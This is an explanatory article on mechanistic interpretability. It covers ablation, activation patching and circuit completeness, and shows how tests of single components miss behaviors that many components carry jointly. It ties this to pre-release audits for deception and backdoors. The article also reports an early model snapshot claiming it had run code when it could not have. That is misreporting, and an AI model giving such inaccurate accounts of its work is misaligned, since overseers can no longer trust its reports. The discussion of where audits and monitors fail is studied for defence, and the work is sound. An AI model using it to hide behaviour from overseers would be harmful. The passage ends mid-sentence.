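# Detecting behavior carried jointly by many components of a neural network

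## Components, behaviors and the tools that inspect them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find which parts of a neural network produce a given behavior, such as recalling a fact or refusing a request, and how they do it. AI companies now use some of their tools to check new models for deception or hidden behavior before release. Many of these tools examine one part at a time, which is enough when a single part produces the behavior. But when many parts produce it together, each can look unimportant by itself, so an investigator who checks them one by one may wrongly rule them all out.

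### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back in, so by the last layer the stream is the sum of what all the earlier parts added. A final step turns that sum into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

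Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates weights over the tokens available to it and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the stream. The head computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the matrices Q and K determine the weights, d is the number of columns in each, and V holds the content to be mixed. Softmax makes the weights positive numbers that sum to one.

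Neurons are the hidden units of the network's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by an activation that depends on the input.

For several years most researchers regarded neurons as poor units of study, because a typical neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. The standard remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the first network's activations with a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, usually spread over many neurons, and researchers label it by looking at the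 text that activates it. The view that neurons are poor units of study is now disputed. A 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

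A component is any part of a neural network that an investigator can examine or switch off separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or a learned feature.

### Turning a behavior into a number

To test what a component contributes, an investigator first needs a score for the behavior. Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model completes with "Rome". A common score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of a wrong answer such as "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this score in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to the field's main experimental technique, because it suits the way a transformer sums its components' outputs. A component that adds a vector to the residual stream adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, but its effect on the probability of "Rome" also depends on what the other components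 add. For example, the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

The logit difference can make an intervention that only damages the model look like an improvement. The damage can push the model's outputs toward uniform guessing, which lowers the wrong answer's logit. Checking the correct and wrong answers' logits separately catches this.

Many behaviors that matter for oversight have no single right token, so investigators count successes, such as the share of prompts on which a model inserts a security flaw into code. Counting suits these behaviors but hides contributions spread across several components. If six components each contribute 0.5 to a logit difference of 3, removing any one lowers the difference to 2.5. "Rome" still wins and accuracy stays perfect, so all six components score zero. If they are removed in sequence, the first five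 removals don't change accuracy, and the sixth component appears to carry the whole behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this distortion and recommend continuous scores for exploratory work.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation means replacing a component's output with an uninformative value and observing what changes. Zero ablation uses zeros, while mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset. Mean ablation is slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. Either method can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use, and these unusual states may account for part of any drop in performance.

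Activation patching replaces a component's output with one taken from another run of the same model. The investigator picks two prompts that differ in one respect, here "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations. The investigator then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one, and measures how far the logit difference moves from "Rome" toward "Paris". Repeating this for every component ranks them by how far each one moves the logit difference.

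The components the experiment can find depend on the second prompt. Both sentences are in English and concern the location of a landmark, so a component that tracks only those facts has the same output in both runs, and patching it has no effect. An Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would reveal components that track the language.

The Colosseum experiment just described is a removal test, or noising, because it starts from the intact run and disables something. Zero and mean ablation are also removal tests. A restoration test, or denoising, starts from the Louvre run, restores a component's original Colosseum activation, and checks whether the model answers "Rome" again. On the prompts tested, a component is necessary for the behavior if removing it breaks the behavior, and sufficient if restoring it brings the behavior back.

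Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. A component in a late layer may be sufficient only because its saved activation comes from a run in which every earlier component worked normally. That activation already includes the effects of the earlier components, so the restoration test can succeed with one late component and miss a dozen earlier ones. A component can also be sufficient without being necessary if another component can do the same job.

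### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher proposes as the mechanism of one behavior. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit, running alone, reproduces the whole model's behavior. To measure it, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and compares scores. If the full model has a logit difference of 3 and the circuit alone reaches 2.7, the circuit recovers 90%. A large enough circuit will recover almost anything, so the percentage has to be judged against the circuit's size. Heimersheim and Nanda consider 80% recovery with 1% of the components more impressive than 90% recovery with 10%.

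*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of experiments on attention heads, uses "faithful" more broadly, for any explanation that correctly predicts what interventions on the model will do.

Completeness is a stricter requirement. A complete circuit contains everything that can produce the behavior, including backup components, which contribute only when another component is disabled. Ablating the circuit and running the rest of the model tests this directly. If "Rome" is still the top prediction, something outside the circuit can produce it.

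A circuit can be faithful but badly incomplete. Suppose either of two separate sets of components can produce the answer "Rome", so each passes the faithfulness test alone. Someone who finds and disables only one set would be wrong to conclude that the behavior is gone, because the other set can still produce it. This error matters much more to an overseer trying to remove a dangerous behavior than to a researcher curious about how a model recalls landmarks. High faithfulness can also mislead because some attention heads consistently lower the right answer's score. A circuit that leaves those heads out can recover more than 100% of the original score while missing half of the heads that help. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this problem as unsolved.

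### Where audits use these tools

Head ablation ranking is the oldest of the one-at-a-time tools. A model with L layers and H heads per layer needs L × H separate ablations. According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for BERT, an early Google language model with 144 heads, and found that most heads contributed very little. Testing heads one at a time is appealing because there are far more combinations to test. BERT's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and current models have far more heads.

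As interest in neurons has revived, researchers have returned to scanning them one at a time. Shone and Dunlap, in a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic, compare each neuron in a finetuned (further trained) model with the same neuron in the original. They tested this on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviors, including backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The scans helped an auditor find those behaviors.

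Of these tools, feature inspection is the most used in release decisions. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists sparse autoencoder features among the practical tools the company tried in its alignment assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the company's methods, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The auditors picked out the features that mattered using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would alter the output. The feature labels included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

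By September the emphasis had moved to natural language autoencoders. The internal analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on one, which takes the model's activation at one token and describes it in ordinary words. In one coding session, an early snapshot of the model wrote that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no means of running code. The autoencoder's description of the activations at those tokens included "never actually ran it in the session".

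A tool like this reads a whole activation vector, to which many components may have contributed, so it might reveal a behavior that a scan of individual neurons would miss. But the description does not identify the components responsible, and the auditors applied the tool mostly to transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged. Anthropic's researchers also note that training these autoencoders does not directly reward faithful explanations, though the researchers did check their case studies by other methods.

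Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted substantially away from the long-term program of breaking models down into components, toward monitoring and toward investigating actual misbehavior. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a similar shift in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

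A modern audit involves more than checking neurons one at a time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the alignment assessment as one of four grounds for thinking severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment very unlikely. Internal analysis is one part of such an assessment. The September card also draws on about 4,100 automated behavioral investigations of each model, which could reveal a joint mechanism that the internal tools missed if one of them happened to elicit it. The one-at-a-time tools matter most for behavior that the tests are unlikely to elicit, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

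### Inert when read, inert when ablated

Feature inspection can miss an important component if nothing in its label, activations or attention pattern looks suspicious. Ablation rankings can also miss an important component if switching it off barely changes the score.

The prominence of a head's attention pattern often doesn't match how much removing the head affects the model. Kadem and Zheng report that in the BERT experiments, some heads with prominent attention patterns could be removed with almost no loss, while some that looked minor proved critical. Voita and colleagues found much the same in 2019. Heads that concentrated on neighboring tokens, a conspicuous pattern, were among the least important when ablated, whereas heads that responded to rare words had lower average attention but were essential for unusual inputs.

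For facts in language models, reading what neurons represent can correct a mistaken conclusion drawn from ablation, the reverse of what happened with the BERT heads. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Ranking neurons by the effect of ablating each one alone would therefore tend to miss the ones involved. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so someone reading them would have a fair chance of noticing the connection.

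A set of components that jointly carries a behavior is hard to detect when neither ablating nor restoring any single member has much effect. Let M be the intact model's score on the behavior, M(S) the score after joint ablation of a set S (ablating all its members in the same run), and E(S) = M − M(S) the effect of the set. A one-at-a-time ablation search misses the set when E({i}) is below the investigator's threshold for every member i, even though E(S) is large. Similarly, a one-at-a-time restoration search misses it when restoring any one member recovers almost nothing, even though restoring all of them recovers the behavior.

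Whether a set meets this condition depends partly on the investigator's choices. If the score is accuracy, the six components that supplied "Rome" meet it and are all missed, because each has an effect of zero on its own even though together they account for everything. If the score is the logit difference, each has an effect of 0.5, a sixth of the total, which is easy to detect. If the same total were spread over six hundred components, each would contribute only 0.005, which is easy to lose in the variation between prompts. A better score does not help when one component fully covers for the loss of another, because the effect of ablating either one alone is then exactly zero.

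## How tests of single components fail

Whether a test of one component finds anything depends on how that component combines with the others. Five toy cases, small enough to check by hand, show which tests fail and why.

### What a set achieves and what its removal costs

Suppose that several components carry a behavior between them. For any set S of these components, let v(S) be the behavior score when only the components in S work and the investigator has ablated the others. Then v(all) is the intact model's score, and v(∅) is the score with every one of them disabled. The removal effect of a set T is

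d(T) = v(all) − v(all without T),

which is the joint ablation effect E(T) in a notation that makes it easier to compare with v. A single removal test measures d({i}) for each component i. A single restoration test measures v({i}) − v(∅), the gain from putting one component back while the others stay disabled. In the toy cases the components work side by side, so restoring one does not bring back the effects of another.

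These numbers depend on what replaces a disabled component's output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tests every subset of its neuron groups, reports that zero ablation and resampling (using an activation from another input) give completely conflicting results for the same neurons. A table of v(S) is therefore specific to one ablation method and one set of prompts. The table also grows quickly, since ten components have 1,024 subsets and a hundred have more than 10³⁰.

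### Five cases

In the simplest case, the contributions add up. If a hundred components each contribute 0.01 to a total score of 1, removing or restoring any one of them changes the score by 0.01. An investigator who keeps only components with an effect of at least 0.05 keeps none. Using a lower threshold requires many prompts because the effect varies between prompts. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the investigator needs 10,000 prompts to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.005, half the size of the effect. Removing ten components together has an effect of 0.1, so with the same standard deviation, 100 prompts give the same relative precision. But the investigator needs some reason to group those ten components.

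In the second case, either of two components A and B is enough for the full score, so v({A}) = v({B}) = v({A,B}) = 1 and v(∅) = 0. Removing only one component doesn't change the score, because the other remains, but removing both lowers it from 1 to 0. Restoration detects both components, since putting back either one raises the score from 0 to 1.

If a behavior requires two components together, removing either one ends the behavior, and restoring either one alone does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. Removing the head, the neuron or either word's input vector stops the model from producing "Prize". Restoring the head alone does nothing if the prompt still has a different word in place of "Peace". Restoring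 the neuron alone does work, because its saved activation already reflects both words.

Ordinary network components can produce both arrangements. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) build each one from a ReLU and two attention heads that output 1 when they work. A ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If x is the sum of the two outputs, ReLU(x − 1) equals 1 only when both heads work, and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals 1 when at least one does. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, they found that connections that had to work together mostly came from heads with different roles, while interchangeable connections came almost entirely from heads with the same role.

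Both tests fail in the fourth case. Suppose the behavior appears when at least two of three components work. Removing one leaves two working, so the score doesn't change. With all three removed, restoring one leaves only one working, so the score doesn't change then either. Combining the removal and restoration results doesn't help, because both are zero for every component. Testing the three pairs reveals the set.

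Testing components in pairs also fails when the behavior requires 60 of 100 components. The first 40 removals have no effect, and the forty-first ends the behavior. Starting with all 100 removed, the first 59 restorations have no effect. If a behavior requires k of n interchangeable components, the smallest removal that breaks it has n − k + 1 members and the smallest restoration that produces it has k. Single removal therefore works only when k = n and single restoration only when k = 1, so both fail at every threshold in between. Two ReLUs are enough to build such a threshold. If each intact component adds 1 to a sum x, then ReLU(x − 59) − ReLU(x − 60) is 0 when x is at most 59 and 1 when x is at least 60.

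An investigator who already knew which 100 components carry a behavior could disrupt it by removing any 41 of them, and there are about 2 × 10²⁸ such sets. But a real model has many thousands of other components, so a random removal that included 41 of the 100 would typically disable about two-fifths of the model and break far more than the behavior under study.

The fifth case, parity, shows that a component can affect the output without predicting it. Suppose ten components each carry one independent bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the output is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. The output is 1 half the time whether a given bit is 0 or 1, so no single bit predicts it. Even nine of the bits together don't predict it. Yet flipping any one bit flips the output on every prompt. Ranking components by how well their individual activations predict the behavior would therefore miss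 all ten, while intervening on them one at a time would find them all.

Intervention can still mislead here, because flipping two bits together leaves the output unchanged. Replacing bits with random values avoids this problem, because the output is then right half the time, however many bits the investigator replaces. If guessing scores 0 and always being right scores 1, randomizing any one bit lowers the score from 1 to 0. Restoring one bit when all ten are random has no effect, because the other nine still leave the output right only half the time.

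Parity may be rare in language models. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a network whose feed-forward layers use Boolean units. During training on parity, the fraction of units that combined two inputs logically jumped from about zero to about 0.48 when the network suddenly learned the task. During training on language, the corresponding signal in the first layer declined steadily over two passes through the data. The paper studies one unusual architecture, so its results are weak evidence about ordinary transformers.

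The last two columns of the results table give the interaction of a pair, which is its joint effect minus the sum of its components' separate effects. The first of these columns gives the interaction when the investigator adds the pair to an otherwise disabled set, and the second when the investigator removes it from the intact set.

| Case | Removing one | Restoring one | Removing a pair | Interaction when adding | Interaction when removing | What fails |
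|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 100 contributions of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | Both single tests, at a threshold of 0.05 |
| Either of two | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 | Single removal |
| Both of two | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 | Single restoration |
| Two of three | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 | Both single tests |
| 60 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both single tests and all tests of pairs |
| Parity of ten bits, random replacement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Reading and single restoration |

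### Why the sign of an interaction reverses

An investigator who counts what A and B add calculates their interaction as

v({A,B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅).

An investigator who counts what their removal costs calculates

d({A,B}) − d({A}) − d({B}).

If A and B are the only components, then d({A,B}) = v({A,B}) − v(∅), d({A}) = v({A,B}) − v({B}) and d({B}) = v({A,B}) − v({A}). Substituting these into the second expression gives v({A}) + v({B}) − v({A,B}) − v(∅), which is the negative of the first expression.

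A backup pair, in which either component is enough, has an adding interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because adding the second component after the first has no further effect. Its removal interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, because removing both components reduces the behavior more than the two single removals combined. For a pair that must work together, the adding interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 and the removal interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive interaction therefore indicates cooperation in an experiment that adds components, but redundancy in one that removes them.

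The two-of-three set has an interaction of +1 both ways because the two calculations put the third component in different states. When the investigator adds A and B to a disabled set, the third component is off and the behavior requires both. When the investigator removes them from the intact set, the third component is on and either A or B is enough. An exact sign reversal requires the other components to be in the same state in both calculations, so this set is not an exception. Whether a pair is "redundant" or "cooperating" can therefore depend on the state of the other components.

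Chen and colleagues ran the removal version on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". They first sorted connections into three kinds (redundant, jointly required and additive) by comparing the circuits found by removal and by restoration. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the model's predictions shifted, repeating this 30 times for each receiving component. Removing two jointly required connections did about as much damage as removing one, as the sign rule predicts. Removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing one redundant connection did little, but the sorting almost guaranteed this result, because the redundant connections were the ones the removal search had left out.

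In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, ablating the unit that distinguishes function words from content words changes next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of log probability. But ablating a block of units together has a larger effect than the sum of the separate ablations' effects. The paper interprets this as redundancy, which agrees with the rule.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the opposite pattern. In Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, its ablation ratio falls from 1.0 for single features to 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. The paper calls this pattern subadditive, interprets it as redundancy and concludes that the model does not logically combine features from the same pathway. But if the ratio divides the effect of joint removal by the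 sum of the single effects, the pattern is evidence against redundancy under the sign rule. One would expect removing a third feature to have almost no effect once two others are gone if all three were required together, or if they sat one after another on a single path.

### Overdetermination and preemption

The backup pair is an old problem in the philosophy of causation. David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) gave the best-known version of the idea that a cause makes a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, in this theory, one actual event causally depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and a single removal test applies it to a component.

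The but-for test fails under overdetermination, when several causes operate and each is sufficient for the effect. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. The test also fails under preemption, when one cause stops another from operating. In the standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second does not fire after seeing the first shoot. If the first had not shot, the second would have, and the dictator would still have died.

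The values of v are the same in both examples, since either cause alone brings about the outcome. But in the actual run, the second cause acts in only one of them. Billy's rock hits the bottle, while the second assassin does nothing. In a network, an overdetermining component is active the whole time, whereas a preempted one becomes active only when another component fails.

Lewis handled preemption with chains of dependence. The bullet in flight depends on the first assassin's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet in flight because the second assassin has already stood down by then. Only the first assassin is therefore connected to the death by a chain. Lewis set symmetrical overdetermination aside because he thought people have no clear judgments about it. Decades later, in *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) still wrote that the simplest counterfactual analysis "breaks down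 in cases of redundant causation". Someone trying to disable a dangerous behavior can't set overdetermination aside, because they have to disable both components however blame should be assigned.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a definition that handles both situations. A set of variables is a cause if changing their values would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values, and if no smaller part of the set passes the same test. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first, so Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact. So Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's isn't.

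To test whether component B takes over only when component A is removed, an investigator can ablate A while holding B's output at its value in the intact run. If B was inactive in that run, it can't compensate, so the score collapses and A's role becomes visible. If B was already performing the same function, the score doesn't change, and only ablating both will reveal their shared role.

When an outcome is overdetermined, Halpern's definition counts a set of factors as the cause and each member as "part of a cause". If lightning and a dropped match would each have burned down a forest alone, only the two together count as the cause. By the same definition, any two members of the two-of-three set form a cause, and so do any 41 members of the 60-of-100 set. A joint ablation search looks for causes of this kind.

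Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of degree. A voter in an 11–0 election makes no difference alone, but would do so if five others had switched sides. The voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1), or one sixth. In general it is 1/(m + 1), where m is the smallest number of other changes that would make the candidate cause decisive. Each member of a backup pair or of the two-of-three set scores 1/2, and each member of the 60-of-100 set scores 1/41. The score shows how many other components an investigator must disable before a single removal has any effect. (Shapley values, another way of dividing credit, instead average a component's contribution over the possible sets of other components.)

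Two contributions can back each other up in one situation and both be necessary in another. Halpern gives an example in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are necessary. If it takes 50, either is sufficient. If it takes 80, the first company is sufficient alone, and the second is neither necessary nor sufficient. Similarly, two components of a model could look redundant on easy prompts but both be necessary on hard ones. Averaging over easy and hard prompts would hide this difference.

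Definitions of causation also disagree about the 80-kilogram version. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, considers a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under Halpern's definition, if Julie could have given nothing, Jane is not part of the cause, because changing Julie's action alone would have saved Bob. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Jane is part of the cause, because Bob survives only if her action changes too. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's status shouldn't depend on Julie's options. Ablation results have the same dependence on the alternative chosen. Zero ablation removes the larger contribution entirely, while mean ablation may only reduce it, so the smaller contributor may matter in one experiment and not in the other.

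### The case that ablation studies miss causes systematically

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies this philosophy to interpretability research. Most causal methods in the field change one component and observe the output, so they have the same weaknesses as the but-for test. Mueller argues that redundancy is probably common in neural networks, because each layer contains many neurons acting at once and some are likely to have similar effects. Researchers can prune networks, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without losing much performance, which suggests that much of the original network was dispensable.

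A search that tests one component at a time can miss components even when their effects are not identical. Suppose two neurons can each drive a later neuron close to its maximum. When both are active, removing either one has a small effect because the other keeps the later neuron near its maximum. Two components with different functions can also look interchangeable on a narrow dataset. Mueller imagines one that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names. On questions where the two kinds of terms occur together, either detector can compensate for the removal of the other.

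Mueller argues against dismissing a few missed components as harmless, because the misses may not be random. If a network encodes some kinds of information more redundantly than others, studies that test one component at a time will keep missing the same kinds. Mueller accepts the objection that effects in networks are matters of degree, so even a redundant component should have some effect, but points out that researchers usually keep only components above a threshold, which reduces a graded effect to a yes-or-no result.

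Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components do the same thing, their effects usually add up, so each one's contribution can be measured. The documented examples were of preemption. The later GPT-2 Small results show redundant connections, but comparing one removal with two doesn't reveal whether both connections were active in the intact run or one took over when the other was removed. There is therefore less evidence for simultaneous overdetermination than for redundancy in general.

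In preemption, if the backup takes over completely when the first component, A, is ablated, d({A}) is zero and simple ablation misses both components. Mueller's statement that simple ablation would find A and miss only the backup is therefore a little too optimistic. It holds when the backup makes up only part of the loss.

Redundancy also affects which circuit a search returns. Greedy pruning tries removing components or connections one after another and keeps those whose removal does damage at that point. When two routes are redundant, it keeps only one. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), small differences in the input data can decide which route survives. Two searches can then return different circuits for the same computation, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the model uses a separate mechanism for each kind of input.

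### Dependence that does not carry through a chain

Mueller's other argument is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived without it. This is also a problem for Lewis, because his chains of dependence would count the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival.

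Suppose that without components A and B, a model produces a score of 3. A lowers the score by 1 but also switches on B, which raises it by 1, so the intact model also scores 3. Ablating B reduces the score to 2. Ablating A removes both effects, so the score stays at 3. A scan that measures only the output therefore keeps B and discards A, even though A activates B.

Mueller, drawing on Halpern's work, gives two conditions that together are enough for dependence to carry through a chain from A to B to the output: A can put B into every state B can take, and every path from A to the output runs through B. Neither condition is likely to hold for a single neuron or attention head, because many other neurons influence B and the number of paths around it grows exponentially with the number of layers between A and the output. All paths between layers do run through the residual stream as a whole,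 but it contains too much at once to be easy to interpret.

Mueller illustrates the problem with Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. Marks and colleagues had earlier found a learned feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing in their circuit fed into this feature, so the circuit didn't explain how the model recognized a sequence. Mueller repeated the search, replacing the output score with the feature's activation, and found features for specific numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the next, and for increasing sequences in the one after that. In a parallel chain, earlier features responded to all commas and later ones only to commas in lists of numbers.

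Measuring these local effects finds steps that an output score misses, but it also adds clutter. The new circuit included features for a particular citation format, perhaps only because such citations were common in the test data. Keeping every local dependence would soon make the circuit too large to understand. Mueller suggests keeping only some dependences, and using more varied data and separate test data to filter out features that matter for only a few inputs.

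### What the remedies cost

Testing every combination of components would catch all redundancy, but the number of tests doubles with each component added. The same difficulty arises outside neural networks. Halpern proves that deciding whether even a single variable is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, though it can miss one member of a redundant pair.

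Using removal and restoration together takes much less computation. Mueller's general version keeps a component if ablating it weakens the behavior or if artificially activating it produces the behavior. This roughly doubles the number of runs. Several search algorithms now combine the two tests. The combination finds backup pairs and pairs that must work together, but it misses the two-of-three set, where neither test shows an effect.

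Repeated scanning helps with preemption. The investigator ablates the components already found, then scans the rest again for any that have become important. Each round requires another full scan. Mueller notes that overdetermination gives no such starting point. In the two-of-three set, ablating any one member would expose the other two, but the first scan would not single out any of them. Ablating each component in turn and rescanning the rest amounts to testing all pairs, and the 60-of-100 set would stay hidden until 40 of its members were already disabled.

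*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) averages over randomly drawn combinations instead of searching for one that reveals a cause. On a synthetic model that included overdetermination and preemption, the method's scores agreed with the exact theory in all ten checks, and it kept working at sizes where exact enumeration became infeasible. But if very few combinations reveal a cause, the sample may contain none of them, and in the worst case finding them takes as much computation as testing every combination.

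## Backup components and self-repair

Researchers first found backup components in 2022, while checking a circuit they had already mapped. The name describes spare components that start working when another component fails. Later experiments suggest that at least some of the recovery after a failure may have another cause, in which components that had been suppressing the behavior stop doing so.

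### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the Mary and John example that Chen and colleagues later used. The right answer in that example is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model favored the right name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's.

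The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use that information to steer later heads' attention away from "John". Three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head, counting from zero) then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

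The researchers used path patching to find the heads that affect the output directly. This method replaces a head's output with one from another prompt, but only along a chosen route through the network. They chose the route to the logits that bypasses all other heads. After finding three name movers, they mean-ablated all three together to check that there were no more. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, heads that had barely mattered before were now the main contributors. The researchers picked the eight strongest that weren't already in the circuit and called them backup name mover heads.

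Four of the eight behave much like the original name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two mostly follow "John". The researchers chose the eight by the size of their effect after the ablation, without requiring that the effect had grown. The ablation can't have changed the outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7, because heads in the same layer work in parallel and neither of these two is in a later layer than any ablated head.

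Meanwhile the negative heads became less negative, and head 10.7 even began to favor the right name. This contributed to the recovery, along with the heads that helped more.

A faithfulness test would not have revealed the backup or negative heads. A smaller circuit without them came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit came within only 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for completeness. They guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

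### The Hydra effect

Dropout is not necessary for this kind of compensation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a language model that Google DeepMind trained without dropout.

"The Hydra Effect" compares two measures of a layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output raises the logit of the model's top prediction, ignoring anything later layers do with that output. Its total effect is how much ablating the layer lowers that logit once all later layers have recomputed. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

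To see why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured every later layer's direct effect before and after. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. In the intact model, the late MLP layers lower the logit of the top prediction, which the researchers call erasure. After the ablation, these layers lowered it less.

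When an attention layer was ablated, other attention layers took over some of its effect and MLP layers erased less. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. But at that depth, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers and very little from other attention layers.

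The paper includes a toy model of each response. Suppose an output is y = x + f, where x normally equals some input u. In the erasure version, f = −x, so y is always zero. In the self-repair version, f is zero while x has its normal value and becomes u when an ablation sets x to zero, so y equals u either way. The ablation leaves y unchanged in both versions, so an investigator who sees only that it had no effect can't tell whether f replaced x's contribution or had been cancelling it all along.

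The experiment covered only one model on one kind of prompt. It also ablated whole attention layers, so it doesn't show which heads compensate or whether the same ones do so each time.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single heads in models from several families, using ordinary text. For the Pythia models, they used a million tokens of the models' training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

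Rushing and Nanda averaged this over the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model family, but it rarely compensated for the whole loss. It also varied greatly between tokens: ablating the same head could lower the correct answer's logit by nearly the head's full direct effect on one token and raise it on another. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism, and identified two mechanisms that contribute.

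The first is LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model calculates logits. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

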